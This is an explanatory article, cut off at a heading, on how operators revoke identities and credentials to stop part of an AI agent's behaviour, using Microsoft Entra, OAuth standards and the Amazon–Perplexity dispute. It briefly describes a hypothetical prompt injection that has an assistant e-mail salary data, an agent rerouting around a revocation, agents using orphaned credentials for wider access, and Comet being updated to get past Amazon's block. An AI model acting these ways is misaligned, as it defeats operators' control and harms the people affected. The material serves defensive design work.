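# Switching off part of an AI agent: how identities, credentials and kinds of action determine what a revocation stops

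## What an operator is trying to single out

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as searching a database, sending an e-mail or paying a bill. Whoever runs the agent, usually a company, is its operator. When an agent does harm, the operator can withdraw something the agent needs to act: its identity, a password, a permission, access to a tool, or authority a person passed to it. Withdrawing any of these before it would otherwise end is called revocation.

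An operator who wants to stop the whole agent can fairly easily choose what to withdraw. Often, though, the agent also does useful work, and the operator wants to stop one behaviour and leave the rest running. Whether they can depends on how well the surrounding systems distinguish one action from another.

Standards bodies are still working on this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "traceable identity" for agents, which means that people can establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ask industry how a company might identify its agents at all, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as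 a task.

### Models, agents and templates

The model takes in text and produces text, but on its own it changes nothing in the world. The agent is the program around the model, which feeds it information and acts on its output. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a workload (a running piece of software) that goes back and forth between a language model and a set of tools until it meets some stopping condition. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. One of the task force's working groups has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

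A tool is a function that the agent can run at the model's request. Many developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires every tool to have a name and a description of the inputs it expects. A tool call is one request to a tool, with an operation and its arguments, such as "get the weather" and "New York". A call's effect is the change it makes outside the agent.

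Companies usually create several agents from one agent template, a shared definition. Microsoft, which calls the template a blueprint, gives the example of a sales assistant blueprint used to create separate agents for North America, South America, large firms, small firms and startups, each with its own identity. An agent instance is one running copy, with its own task, memory and session. A session is the series of exchanges that belong to one piece of work.

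One instance of a template can go wrong while the others work properly. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the same prompt may lead an agent to different actions on different occasions, and concludes that behaviour cannot serve as a sign of identity. An operator therefore cannot reliably recognise the faulty instance by how it behaves, and needs some other way to tell it from the rest.

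### The path of one tool call

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department asks an agent to tell a supplier that its invoice has arrived. The agent program receives the clerk's words and, if the clerk has signed in, the clerk's identity. The request also delegates some of the clerk's authority to the agent, but how much is hard to say. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an instruction such as "triage these tickets" states a goal but omits details a computer could check, such as the permitted operations, the recipients and the time limit.

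The agent then sends the model the request, the operator's standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the results of earlier calls. The model replies with the name of a tool, here one that sends e-mail, and its arguments (an address, a subject and a text). The model now has both the reason for the action and its full contents, but it should have no means of carrying the action out on its own. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues forbids giving the model access to the agent's credentials, because hostile text hidden in a document could manipulate the model into disclosing them.

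A credential is a secret or signed token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. To get one for this call, the agent program turns to the identity provider, the system that registers identities and issues their tokens. The agent proves who it is and receives an access token, a credential that is usually short-lived and lets its holder make certain requests to a service. Under OAuth 2.0, the standard that most such systems follow, a typical token has four entries that matter here:

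- the agent that asked for it
- the user on whose behalf the agent acts, if there is one
- the service that should accept it
- the scope, a label for the permitted operations

The identity provider receives this information but nothing about the message. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope such as "email.send" covers every e-mail to anyone. The identity provider also might not be notified of each e-mail, because an agent can normally use one token for many calls.

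The call goes out with the token attached and reaches an enforcement point, where a system allows or refuses the request. This may be a gateway, a checkpoint through which a company routes its agents' traffic. In the version of MCP that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July 2026, every request over the web carries the tool's name in its header, the outer part of the message, so a gateway can refuse all calls to the e-mail tool without opening the contents. A tool's author can also choose arguments to be copied into the header. A gateway that reads only headers can distinguish sending e-mail from reading a ledger, but to distinguish a harmful e-mail from a harmless one, it would need the e-mail's text and some way to judge it.

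The same release removed sessions from the protocol. Each request is now self-contained and includes a description of the program that sent it. In the project's example, this description is a program name and version number, which every copy of the program would share. A company that wants its gateway to identify which instance made a call, or for which conversation, has to supply that information some other way.

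The service that does the work, in this case the mail service, comes last. It checks a credential, accepts the message and delivers it to the supplier as an e-mail from the company's address. The mail service has the recipient, the text and the credential, but it never received the clerk's request or the model's reasons. Surapani and colleagues warn that a service at this end of the path often has only the credential holder's identity to rely on. The result then goes back to the agent, which passes it to the model, and the model either picks another tool or finishes.

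No enforcement point on this path has both full context and full control. A check next to the model has the most context but misses any call that takes another route. The service at the far end can refuse every request that reaches it, but it has the least information about why each one was made. Surapani and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a calendar invitation contains a line asking the user's assistant to e-mail salary information to an outside address. A gateway at the mail service would receive a valid token and an external recipient. Without a record of how the request arose, it could only block all external mail or let this message through. Though the example is hypothetical, this limit follows quite directly from what each component receives.

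### Three invoice agents

A hypothetical company runs three invoice agents, A1, A2 and A3, built from one template. Each reads the ledger, sends e-mail and submits payments. They share one mail credential, so the mail service receives the same proof of permission whichever agent sends a message. One day A2 starts sending suppliers wrong bank details. Its ledger work and payments are still correct, and A1 and A3 are working normally.

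"Stop A2" would also stop A2's payments, which suppliers are waiting for. "Stop the e-mails" would also stop messages from A1 and A3. "Stop the wrong bank details" is closest to what the operator wants, but no component on the path can detect which details are wrong. The operator therefore has to specify more precisely which actions should end before choosing what to disable.

### The revocation target

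The revocation target is the set of future actions the operator wants to stop. It excludes past actions, since revocation cannot recall an e-mail that a supplier has already read. Six fields describe the set, and most of them have a counterpart in Surapani and colleagues' notation for a single tool call.

| Field | Question | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who acts? | A2 |
| Authority | On whose behalf? | Anyone for whom A2 works |
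| Credential | With which proof of permission? | The shared mail credential |
| Operation | What does the call do? | Sends an e-mail |
| Object | To what or whom? | Messages to suppliers that contain bank details |
| Start | From what time? | From the operator's decision onwards |

The fifth row involves a choice. The operator wants to stop A2 from sending wrong bank details, but nobody can list in advance which of its future messages will be wrong. So the operator targets every message containing bank details that A2 would send to suppliers, including any that would have been right. Another operator might also target A2's payments, suspecting that whatever caused the errors in the e-mails will affect the payments next. The definition allows for this kind of judgement about the cause of the fault.

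Changing one field can change the right response. Suppose A2 is sound but someone has stolen the mail credential. The actor field now reads "anyone", the object field reads "any message", and the target is everything that anyone does with that credential. Disabling the credential is then the right response. When A2 alone is at fault, the same step also cuts off two sound agents. In *VERA*, a proposal for revoking authority among agents that delegate to one another, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) argue for this reason that an operator must settle the target before choosing the mechanism. Otherwise the operator has nothing to judge the mechanism against and ends up treating whatever it stops as the goal.

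### Counting the two errors

Once the target is fixed, a revocation can go wrong in two ways. Over-revocation is the stopping of legitimate actions outside the target, and its size is the number of such actions. Under-revocation is the failure to stop actions inside the target, and its size is the number of unwanted actions that continue. Write $S$ for the actions in the target and $B$ for the actions that a given revocation blocks. Then

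$$\text{over-revocation} = |B \setminus S|, \qquad \text{under-revocation} = |S \setminus B|,$$

where $B \setminus S$ means everything in $B$ that is not in $S$, and the bars mean the number of items. Liu and colleagues define the errors by the same two differences but count the agents that lose authority. For the invoice case that unit is too coarse: A2 is a single agent with some actions that should stop and others that should go on.

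Disabling the shared mail credential brings under-revocation to zero, provided that A2 has no other way to send e-mail, but it also stops every legitimate e-mail from all three agents. Reducing one error does not always mean accepting more of the other, however. If the operator withdraws A2's permission to submit payments, the payments stop and the e-mails continue, so both error counts are above zero and the revocation is a bad one whatever the operator's priorities.

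The counts can be hard to obtain. Over-revocation concerns actions that never took place, so the operator has to estimate them, most likely from what the agents did in earlier weeks. The agent may also change course when a system refuses it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends passing a tool's error messages back to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This is useful when a date is in the wrong format, but after a revocation it could lead A2 to look for another way to reach the supplier, such as a note attached to a payment. If the target covered only e-mail, the operator would record no under-revocation while suppliers went on receiving wrong bank details. An operator who wants to prevent an effect should name every operation that can produce it.

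Both counts also treat all actions as equal, although one misdirected payment may do more harm than a hundred delayed e-mails. The operator can weigh actions by their harm later, when choosing between a narrow stop and a broad one.

### What the operator can disable

A revocable unit is anything an operator can disable on its own, and whoever builds the system chooses the units at that time. According to Microsoft, an administrator of Entra, its identity product, can disable one agent identity or the whole blueprint behind a family of agents, and can also block tokens for broad categories of identities. Microsoft says the blueprint holds the credentials these agents use, so the whole family shares them. "Sends wrong bank details" is not one of these units, and it is hard to see how it could be, because nobody knew of that behaviour when they set up the identities.

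In the invoice case, the operator sees an effect, a message in a supplier's inbox, and has to work out which unit to switch off. The template covers everything that all three agents do. The mail credential covers e-mail from all three. A2's identity covers the ledger, the payments and, nominally, A2's e-mails. Yet disabling that identity might not stop any e-mails, because the mail service checks only the shared credential and A2's program may still hold a copy. The unwanted messages are the ones A2 sends with the shared credential, and the company never built a unit that covers only those.

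## What counts as one agent

The company in the invoice example has three agents because someone registered three. It could just as easily have put them all under one identity, or given A2 a new identity for every invoice. That choice determines what the operator can switch off separately.

### Seven levels of identity

An identity can belong to a model, a product, a deployment or a single task, in order from largest to smallest. A product is software that people know by one name, such as an AI browser. A deployment is a template set up for one team or purpose, and it may run as several instances at once. An agent can also start a sub-agent to do part of its work.

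| Level | What disabling it stops | What it costs to maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every agent that relies on the model, whatever its template | Very little: a version name and a place to refuse requests to the model |
| Product | Everyone's use of the product, good and bad | One label, and a way to check that software using the label is genuine |
| Template | All agents of one kind, such as A1, A2 and A3 | One registration |
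| Deployment | One team's agent, with all its running copies | A registration, permissions and a responsible person for each deployment |
| Instance | One running copy and its session | A new identity whenever a copy starts, which services must receive and check |
| Task | One piece of work | The same as for an instance, but more often, plus a record of what each identity was for |
| Sub-agent | One part of a larger job, which the parent may give to a new helper | An identity for each helper and a link to its parent |

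Revoking a unit lower in the table stops less legitimate work, but these smaller units require more upkeep. Under-revocation often increases too, which is easier to overlook, because revoking a small unit works well only when the fault is confined to that unit. If A2 sends wrong bank details because of a mistake in the template's instructions, disabling one instance of A2 leaves the mistake in place for the next.

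### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which is now generally available, in practice gives each deployment its own identity. In the sales assistant example, the agent for North America has one identity, and disabling that identity would stop the agent for every salesperson who uses it.

A blueprint's agents share its credentials, which can be certificates, secret strings or an arrangement to trust another system's tokens. An agent identity has no credentials of its own, so when A2 needs a token, its program uses the blueprint's credential to request one from Entra in A2's name. Entra checks that a user or administrator has consented to the scopes A2 requests, then issues a token with A2 as its subject. If A2 is working for a signed-in clerk, the token's subject is the clerk and its actor is A2.

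Disabling one identity may not stop the program that uses it. Microsoft describes the blueprint as authorised to impersonate the identities it created. If A2's program can use the blueprint's credential, it could presumably still request a token as A1 after an administrator disables A2. Disabling one identity is therefore most reliable when a separate component holds the credential and controls which identity each program may use.

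Microsoft's current guide to managing agents sets out what disabling does at each of three scopes:

- One identity. Entra stops issuing tokens to that agent. Administrators can do this, and so can the agent's owners and its sponsors, the people accountable for it.
- One blueprint. Nobody can create new identities from it, and Entra blocks the existing ones.
- The whole organisation. A policy blocks every agent identity from signing in.

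Disabling the invoice blueprint would therefore stop A1, A2 and A3 together. A different page, Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, is less clear. It describes disabling one blueprint or identity "without affecting others", which, read alone, could suggest that a blueprint's agents keep running after it is disabled. The phrase most likely refers to agents from other blueprints, but a cautious operator would try the switch on a test blueprint before relying on it in an emergency.

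The organisation-wide option uses Conditional Access, Entra's system of rules about who may obtain a token. Microsoft offers three ready-made policies for agents. The first blocks agent identities. The second blocks the user accounts that some agents have for systems that accept only user accounts. The third blocks people from signing in to agents, but does not affect agents that work unattended or on behalf of another agent. If the company applied only the third policy, clerks could no longer ask A2 to write to a supplier, but a payment run that A2 starts by itself every night would continue. Microsoft recommends running each policy in report-only mode first to see what it would block.

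Even a Conditional Access policy that blocks all agent identities has gaps. It does not apply when a blueprint requests a token to create new agent identities, so new ones can still be created, although they cannot sign in while the policy is active. A larger gap is that the policy may not cover older agents. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, two Microsoft products for building agents, may have registered them as service principals, the ordinary accounts that Entra gives to software. Some carry a tag marking them as AI agents, but they have no agent identity, so the policy does not cover them. Microsoft has published guides for moving such agents to the new system. Until a company moves them, it needs a separate list of them.

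A block can also lead agents to run under identities it doesn't cover. Microsoft warns that when agent identities are unavailable, some of its products may fall back on ordinary service principals, which lack agent-specific tracking and controls, and that teams may do the same with their own agents. The operator's policy would then appear to cover every agent while a growing number ran outside it.

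Re-enabling an agent restores access and token issuance, whichever scope the administrator used. Whatever was wrong with the agent also returns, unless somebody has fixed it in the meantime.

### A new identity for every task

An Entra identity can last for years. In *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, Artis (2026) argues instead that each agent instance should receive an identity when it starts, and that nobody should reuse that identity after the task ends. The article promotes Artis's own design, which builds on SPIFFE, an open framework for giving running software a cryptographic identity, one it can prove with a secret key.

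An orchestrator is the program that starts agents and assigns them tasks. When it starts an agent, it requests the permissions the task requires from a broker, a service that issues credentials. The broker checks the request against the maximum permissions the application may have, then issues a token that lasts five minutes by default. The agent's identity records which orchestrator created it, its task and which instance it is. If the task runs long, the agent can renew its token a limited number of times, but never with wider permissions.

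An operator can then revoke a single token, everything one agent holds, everything issued for one task, or a whole chain of agents that delegated to each other. These options are much finer-grained than Entra's three scopes. For example, the operator could stop A2's work on one invoice without affecting its work on forty others.

Artis supports the case for short lives with an estimate. If 100 agents at a time finish their tasks in two minutes but hold tokens that last 15 minutes, each token outlives its task by 13 minutes. Over 1,000 rounds a day, that adds up to 21,666 hours in which a stolen token would still work. The figure is somewhat too high because only 720 two-minute rounds fit into a day one after another, but the corrected total is still large, at 15,600 hours. The corrected example also involves 72,000 new identities a day, and someone has to record them if anyone is to work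 out later which agent did what.

The bigger problem is that a fault can persist after the identity is revoked. Suppose A2 gets a new identity for each task and sends wrong bank details while handling invoice 812. The operator revokes the identity for that task, which stops the rest of the task. The orchestrator then gets a new identity from the broker for invoice 813. If the wrong details came from A2's stored notes, A2 will send them again. To prevent this, the operator has to tell the broker to refuse the orchestrator's requests for A2, which blocks something that lasts longer than a single task. Each identity includes the name of the orchestrator that created it, so an enforcement point might also refuse every identity containing that name, provided it can match part of an identity.

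### IDs that other organisations can read

Entra identities work only inside the organisation that created them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that visit many services run by other people, and proposes an ID for each instance. It defines an instance as one initial user together with one context window, the text a model works from in a conversation, so a typical chat session is one instance. The ID would have one part shared by all instances of the system and another unique to the instance. It could also link to information such as past incidents and the IDs of any agents that the instance created.

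They illustrate such IDs with a hypothetical agent that collects recommendations from many websites, then malfunctions and begins to spam discussion forums. Each forum blocks the agent and reports its ID to the deployer, the company that runs the AI system for its users. After receiving several complaints about the same ID, the deployer investigates and shuts the agent down. Without a common ID, a forum could revoke the agent's access token or block its network address, but the agent could move on to the next service. The tokens would not help anyone connect the complaints either, because each service issues its own.

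The scheme works only if people can trust the IDs. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker might forge an ID or attach somebody else's to a different agent. If deployers shut agents down because of complaints, an attacker could presumably use such an ID to get a well-behaved agent switched off. Long-lived IDs also put privacy at risk, since websites could track them across sites, much as they do with cookies. And people who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID or answer complaints.

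For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents make payments or contact people. For example, a service might let in an agent without an ID but limit how many requests it can make.

### Should an identity be fixed or temporary?

Booth and colleagues put this question to industry in their February 2026 concept paper. They also asked whether an agent's identity should depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce that. Comments closed on April 2. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of them. It now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the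 page uses in place of AI.) The project's planned practice guide has not yet been published.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article drawing on the comments, gives some idea of where the project is heading. It argues that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the person or system operating them, and that short-lived agents need equally short-lived credentials. It is less clear about how long an identifier should last.

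A credential should expire quickly, so that a stolen one does less harm, but a name should last at least as long as any fault that an operator might want to block. A fault in a prompt or a memory can last for months. A company can meet both needs by giving each deployment a fixed identity and each task a temporary label under it. The designs of Chan and colleagues and of Artis already allow for something like this, since each combines a longer-lived part with a part that belongs to one instance. Hardware seems a poor basis for an agent's identity. If A2's identity depended on one server, moving A2 to another would give it a new identity, and any block on A2 would lapse.

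### When a changed agent is still the same agent

Anyone who revokes an agent by name assumes that the name still refers to the thing that went wrong. Agents change often enough to make this doubtful. A company may replace the model, edit the prompt, clear the memory or add a tool, and identity systems differ in how they treat these changes.

Under Chan and colleagues' scheme, a system gets a new identifier when its underlying model is replaced or fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples), because fine-tuning can change how the system behaves. They suggest keeping the old ID when a user reopens a saved conversation, since the conversation's history still affects what the instance will do. If the user regenerates a reply and continues from the new one, the new branch gets its own ID and a link to the original.

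By contrast, Microsoft Entra's list of what makes up an agent identity includes an identifier, a display name, a sponsor and a blueprint, but no model, prompt or memory, so a company could replace all three and keep the identity. The display name can also change, so an operator should use the identifier when choosing what to block. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for registering AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, likewise gives each system a persistent identifier and lists the base model and version as details in its record.

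Neither approach is right for every purpose. For deciding whether a revocation should still apply after an agent changes, a reasonable test is whether the change removed the suspected cause of the problem. As the invoice agents show, the result can be very different from going by the agent's name.

Suppose A2 began to make mistakes after a model update. A1 and A3 probably received the same update, so blocking A2 stops only one of the three agents that may have the fault. If the cause was instead a faulty line in A2's prompt that someone has since deleted, the block stops an agent that no longer has the fault until someone remembers to lift it. A fault in a shared tool, such as an outdated entry in a supplier directory, will affect any agent that uses the tool, whatever the agent is called.

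Memory is the most difficult case because it can be copied to an agent that the revocation doesn't cover. Suppose A2 saved a wrong account number in its notes. An administrator disables A2, and a colleague who wants the work to continue creates A4 from the same template and copies A2's notes across. A2 stays blocked, but A4 sends suppliers the wrong number. Chan and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their own scheme, where a user can copy the contents of an old conversation into a new one and leave the deployer with no link between the two. They suggest comparing the inputs of different instances, but only for high-stakes uses, because it would mean reading users' conversations.

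An operator can reduce the problem by recording the model version, prompt, memory and tools that the agent had when it went wrong, and which of these the block applies to. Chan and colleagues also mention identifiers for an instance between two points in time, which would let an operator block A2 as it has been since Tuesday without blocking the earlier version. Whoever lifts the block needs the same record. For an agent that attackers have compromised, Microsoft advises replacing the credentials before re-enabling it, or retiring the identity. New credentials address theft, but they don't correct a wrong account number in A2's notes.

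### Agents that use a person's login

Many agents have no identity of their own. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal or work passwords, and that developers often run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, finds that services often cannot tell an agent's actions from its user's.

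If a clerk lets an agent use her login, the company has no separate account to disable for the agent. Suspending her account stops both her and the agent. Changing her password lets her keep working, but it stops the agent only until she gives it the new one. Removing the agent from her computer would stop only the agent, but the company would have to know it was there. NIST points out that agents on people's own machines make a central register of agents hard to keep.

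South argues that delegation should replace this kind of impersonation. The agent would remain identifiable as a separate party and would show that it acts for the clerk and within what limits. Entra follows this pattern when it issues tokens that name the clerk as subject and the agent as actor. For systems that require a user account, Entra can create one for the agent. The account is marked as belonging to an AI agent and paired with a single agent identity. An administrator can block such accounts without affecting any human's account.

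An organisation can use these remedies if it controls both the agent and the login. An outside website controls neither. The initial scope of Booth and colleagues' project excluded agents from untrusted outside sources. NIST says that such sites may have difficulty telling an agent from a human, especially when the user has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, is in the early stages of developing ways to issue agents their own proof of identity linked to a user.

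### Amazon, Perplexity and the Comet browser

The best-known dispute over this problem concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its assistant can shop for the user. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains why a shop has trouble recognising the assistant. It works inside the user's browser and clicks the same buttons the user would. If it shares the browser's cookies, the small files that keep someone signed in, its requests come from the customer's own session. Comet also sends the same browser description as Google Chrome.

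Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, which it says is necessary to protect its customers. It regards the way Comet describes itself to websites as a false identity. The blog Educated Guesswork replies that browsers have imitated one another for years because websites often withhold features from browsers they do not recognise. Chrome's own description includes the names Mozilla and Safari. The blog also argues that customers should decide how they shop, and that an assistant that ignores sponsored products may serve them better than Amazon's own pages. Either way, an agent's maker has little reason to label it if websites would mainly use the label to block it.

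According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier to block Comet on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. On October 31, Amazon's lawyer sent a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), telling Perplexity to stop using Comet's agents in the store. Amazon then sued, and a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off the site while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended that order in March 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

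The Ninth Circuit set the order aside on August 4, 2026. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law, both of which depend on who gained access to a computer. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises the ruling, a customer who gives Perplexity's agent a task on Amazon is the one who gains access. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the agent as "a tool, not a person". The judges limited the ruling to these laws and facts, and added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

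Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

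The ruling fits the technical situation fairly well, because the court treated the customer as the one acting and Amazon can easily identify the customer's account. But an account is a poor unit for stopping an agent, because suspending it also locks out the customer. Amazon's terms of service are similarly limited because they bind customers, and enforcing them against a customer is an odd way to deal with a fault in Perplexity's software. Commenting on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether customers might now face legal claims themselves.

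Amazon has blocked a second agent, Meta's assistant Muse, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon from Muse. On the evening of September 20, customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began getting a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's conditions of use. Constantin reports Amazon's complaint that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, so Amazon must have found some other way to recognise it. Recognising the product does not let Amazon identify which copy of Muse is misbehaving. The block applies to all copies, including those that were buying exactly what their users had asked for.

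## What disabling a credential stops

An operator can withdraw an agent's identity, and can also withdraw the credentials the agent presents with its requests. How much withdrawing the credentials stops depends on who else uses them and what other credentials the agent can access.

### Kinds of credential

The simplest kind of credential is a static API key, a secret string that a service gives to a customer and accepts until somebody cancels it. NIST points out that such a key gives broad access to the service and does not prove who is calling, since any program with a copy can use it. A service account is an account for software instead of a person. Several programs can sign in to it, sometimes with separate keys, so an operator can cancel one key or disable the whole account.

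A bearer token is an access token that works for whoever presents it. A key-bound token works only if the program presenting it also proves, with each request, that it has the matching private key. NIST recommends DPoP, an OAuth method for binding tokens to keys, as a protection against token theft. DPoP doesn't help when A2 itself is at fault, because A2's program has the private key and can supply the proof each time it sends a supplier the wrong bank details.

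A capability token carries its own limits. One design is the macaroon, which Google researchers published in 2014. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it without asking the service that issued it. The service starts with a secret root key $k$ and computes a code $s_0$ from the key and the token's identifier. Each new restriction $c_i$ produces a new code from the previous one:

$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{id}), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

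HMAC is a function that turns a key and a text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Someone who receives only the latest code can therefore add restrictions but cannot remove earlier ones. The service still has the original key $k$, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the request meets every restriction.

The company could give each invoice agent a copy of one mail macaroon, restricted to messages to suppliers. If the mail service cancels the root key, all three copies stop working. To be able to stop A2's copy alone, the company has to prepare before giving A2 the copy, for example by adding the restriction "only while A2 is on the active list". This works only if the mail service can look up the list and A2 never gets the original.

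| Credential | Who can use it | What it permits | What revoking it stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Anyone with a copy | Often everything the customer can do in that service | Every program that uses the key | Other keys to the same service |
| Service account | Every program that can sign in to it | Whatever the account may do, sometimes in several services | New sign-ins by all those programs | Possibly tokens the programs already have |
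| Bearer token | Anyone with a copy | Its scopes, until it expires | That token, at services that learn of the revocation | Possibly the means to get another |
| Key-bound token | Only a program with the private key | The same as a bearer token | The same as for a bearer token | The private key |
| Token naming user and agent | Anyone with a copy, unless it is also key-bound | What the agent may do for that user | That token | The user's own access, and any token the agent has exchanged it for |
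| Macaroon | Anyone with a copy | What the original permits, minus the added restrictions | With the root key, the original and all copies | Macaroons from other root keys |

### A token that names the clerk and A2

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out a standard way to swap one token for another, also known as RFC 8693. When A2 works for a clerk, its program can present one token for the clerk and one for A2, and receive a new token that names both. Decoded, the new token might look like this:

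```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "exp": 1796468700,
  "scope": "email.send",
  "sub": "clerk@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-A2"
  }
}
```

The first three fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. As in Entra's tokens, the subject ("sub") is the clerk and the actor ("act") is A2. A mail service that reads both fields could refuse all requests from A2, or only those A2 makes for this clerk. Either way, the clerk's own e-mails would still go out.

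If A2's program presents only the clerk's token, the new token does not name an actor. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the mail service cannot tell A2 from the clerk. Under the standard, the identity provider decides whether to issue a token that names both the clerk and A2. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing standards lack a consistent way to record the actor across different types of token, so a service trying to block A2 may not find A2's name in the expected place.

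Even when A2's name is present, the service may have to ignore it. If A2 passes its work to a helper agent, the helper becomes the actor and A2's name moves to a second "act" field inside the first. Jones and colleagues treat the inner names as history and forbid services to use them when deciding whether to grant access. A mail service that follows this rule would still accept requests from A2's helper after blocking A2.

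The exchange also does not firmly link the new token to the old one. If an operator revokes the clerk's original token, the token A2 received in return may keep working, although some products may cancel both. In the standard's examples, the new token lasts a minute in one case and an hour in another.

### What OAuth revocation promises

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), published as RFC 7009, defines a standard request for cancelling an OAuth token. The request is mainly for cleanup. When a person logs out or removes an app, the app uses it to tell the identity provider that it no longer needs its token. According to the RFC, the request is not generally meant to counter token theft and abuse.

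A program that asks the identity provider to revoke a token has to identify itself, and the provider refuses unless it issued the token to that same program. If A2 misbehaves, the request would have to come from A2's own program or from someone with that program's login details. Instead, an operator will normally use the identity provider's administrative controls, which the standard allows for but does not describe.

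Revocation requests also vary in what they cancel. Many programs hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they use to get new access tokens. The standard requires identity providers to be able to revoke refresh tokens, but only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens. A provider that can revoke both should cancel the associated access tokens when it revokes a refresh token. When it revokes an access token, the standard allows it to cancel the refresh token too, but doesn't require this. If an operator cancels A2's access token, A2 may therefore use its refresh token to get a new one moments later.

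Some access tokens contain everything a service needs to check them, so the service has no reason to contact the identity provider. News of a revocation won't reach it unless the two have some other means of communication. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention such a means but do not standardise it.

The identity provider's reply can also be misleading, because it reports success even if the token was invalid to begin with. The rationale is that the request was meant to make the token invalid, and it already is. Someone who pastes in the wrong string therefore gets the same reply as someone who cancels the right token. It would be wise to check afterwards that the service refuses the agent.

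*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a newer draft, comes closer to what an operator needs in an emergency. It proposes a request that a company's security software could send to an identity provider to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again. However, revoking all the clerk's tokens would interrupt her own work as well as A2's work for her.

### One key, many agents

A credential rarely corresponds to one agent, because one key may serve many agents and one agent may hold many keys. Suppose the invoice company has these four credentials:

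| Credential | Who uses it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Mail key | A1, A2 and A3 | E-mail |
| Payments account | A1, A2, A3 and the payroll program | Payments |
| Clerk's login | The clerk, and A2 since she gave it her password | E-mail and the ledger |
| A2's ledger token | A2 | The ledger |

If the operator cancels the mail key, A1 and A3 can no longer send e-mail, but A2 can still write to suppliers from the clerk's account. Write $K(a, o)$ for the set of credentials with which agent $a$ can carry out operation $o$. Disabling a set of credentials $D$ stops the agent from carrying out that operation only if

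$$K(a, o) \subseteq D,$$

that is, only if $D$ includes every credential in $K(a, o)$. For A2 and e-mail, these are the mail key and the clerk's login. Disabling both stops A2's e-mails, along with those of A1 and A3, and locks the clerk out of her e-mail and the ledger. The operator could avoid this collateral damage only if each credential in the set belonged to A2 alone and opened nothing but e-mail. Even then, A2's correct e-mails would stop along with the wrong ones.

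The operator also has to know what is in the set. NIST reports that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, and warns that an agent may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain wider access. A list based on the company's official records could easily miss some of these credentials.

NIST attributes the problem to the familiar bad habits of sharing credentials, using long-lived keys and granting overly broad access. Sharing a credential makes it hard to tell who did what, which matters especially for financial transactions and health records. Long-lived keys are popular because they are often the fastest way to get a prototype working. Broad roles and permissions often remain even after a move to a modern authorisation system. NIST recommends narrow tokens that only one service accepts, and points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth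 extension for describing permissions in more detail than scopes allow.

There is little good data on how common these habits are. Techzine's *Okta launches platform to secure AI agents* reports that only 22 percent of organisations treat agents as independent entities with their own identities. Okta sells identity software, and the article doesn't name a sample or sponsor for the figure. The figure also measures shared credentials imperfectly, because a company can register every agent separately and still give them all the same mail key.

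### Keeping the real key in a broker

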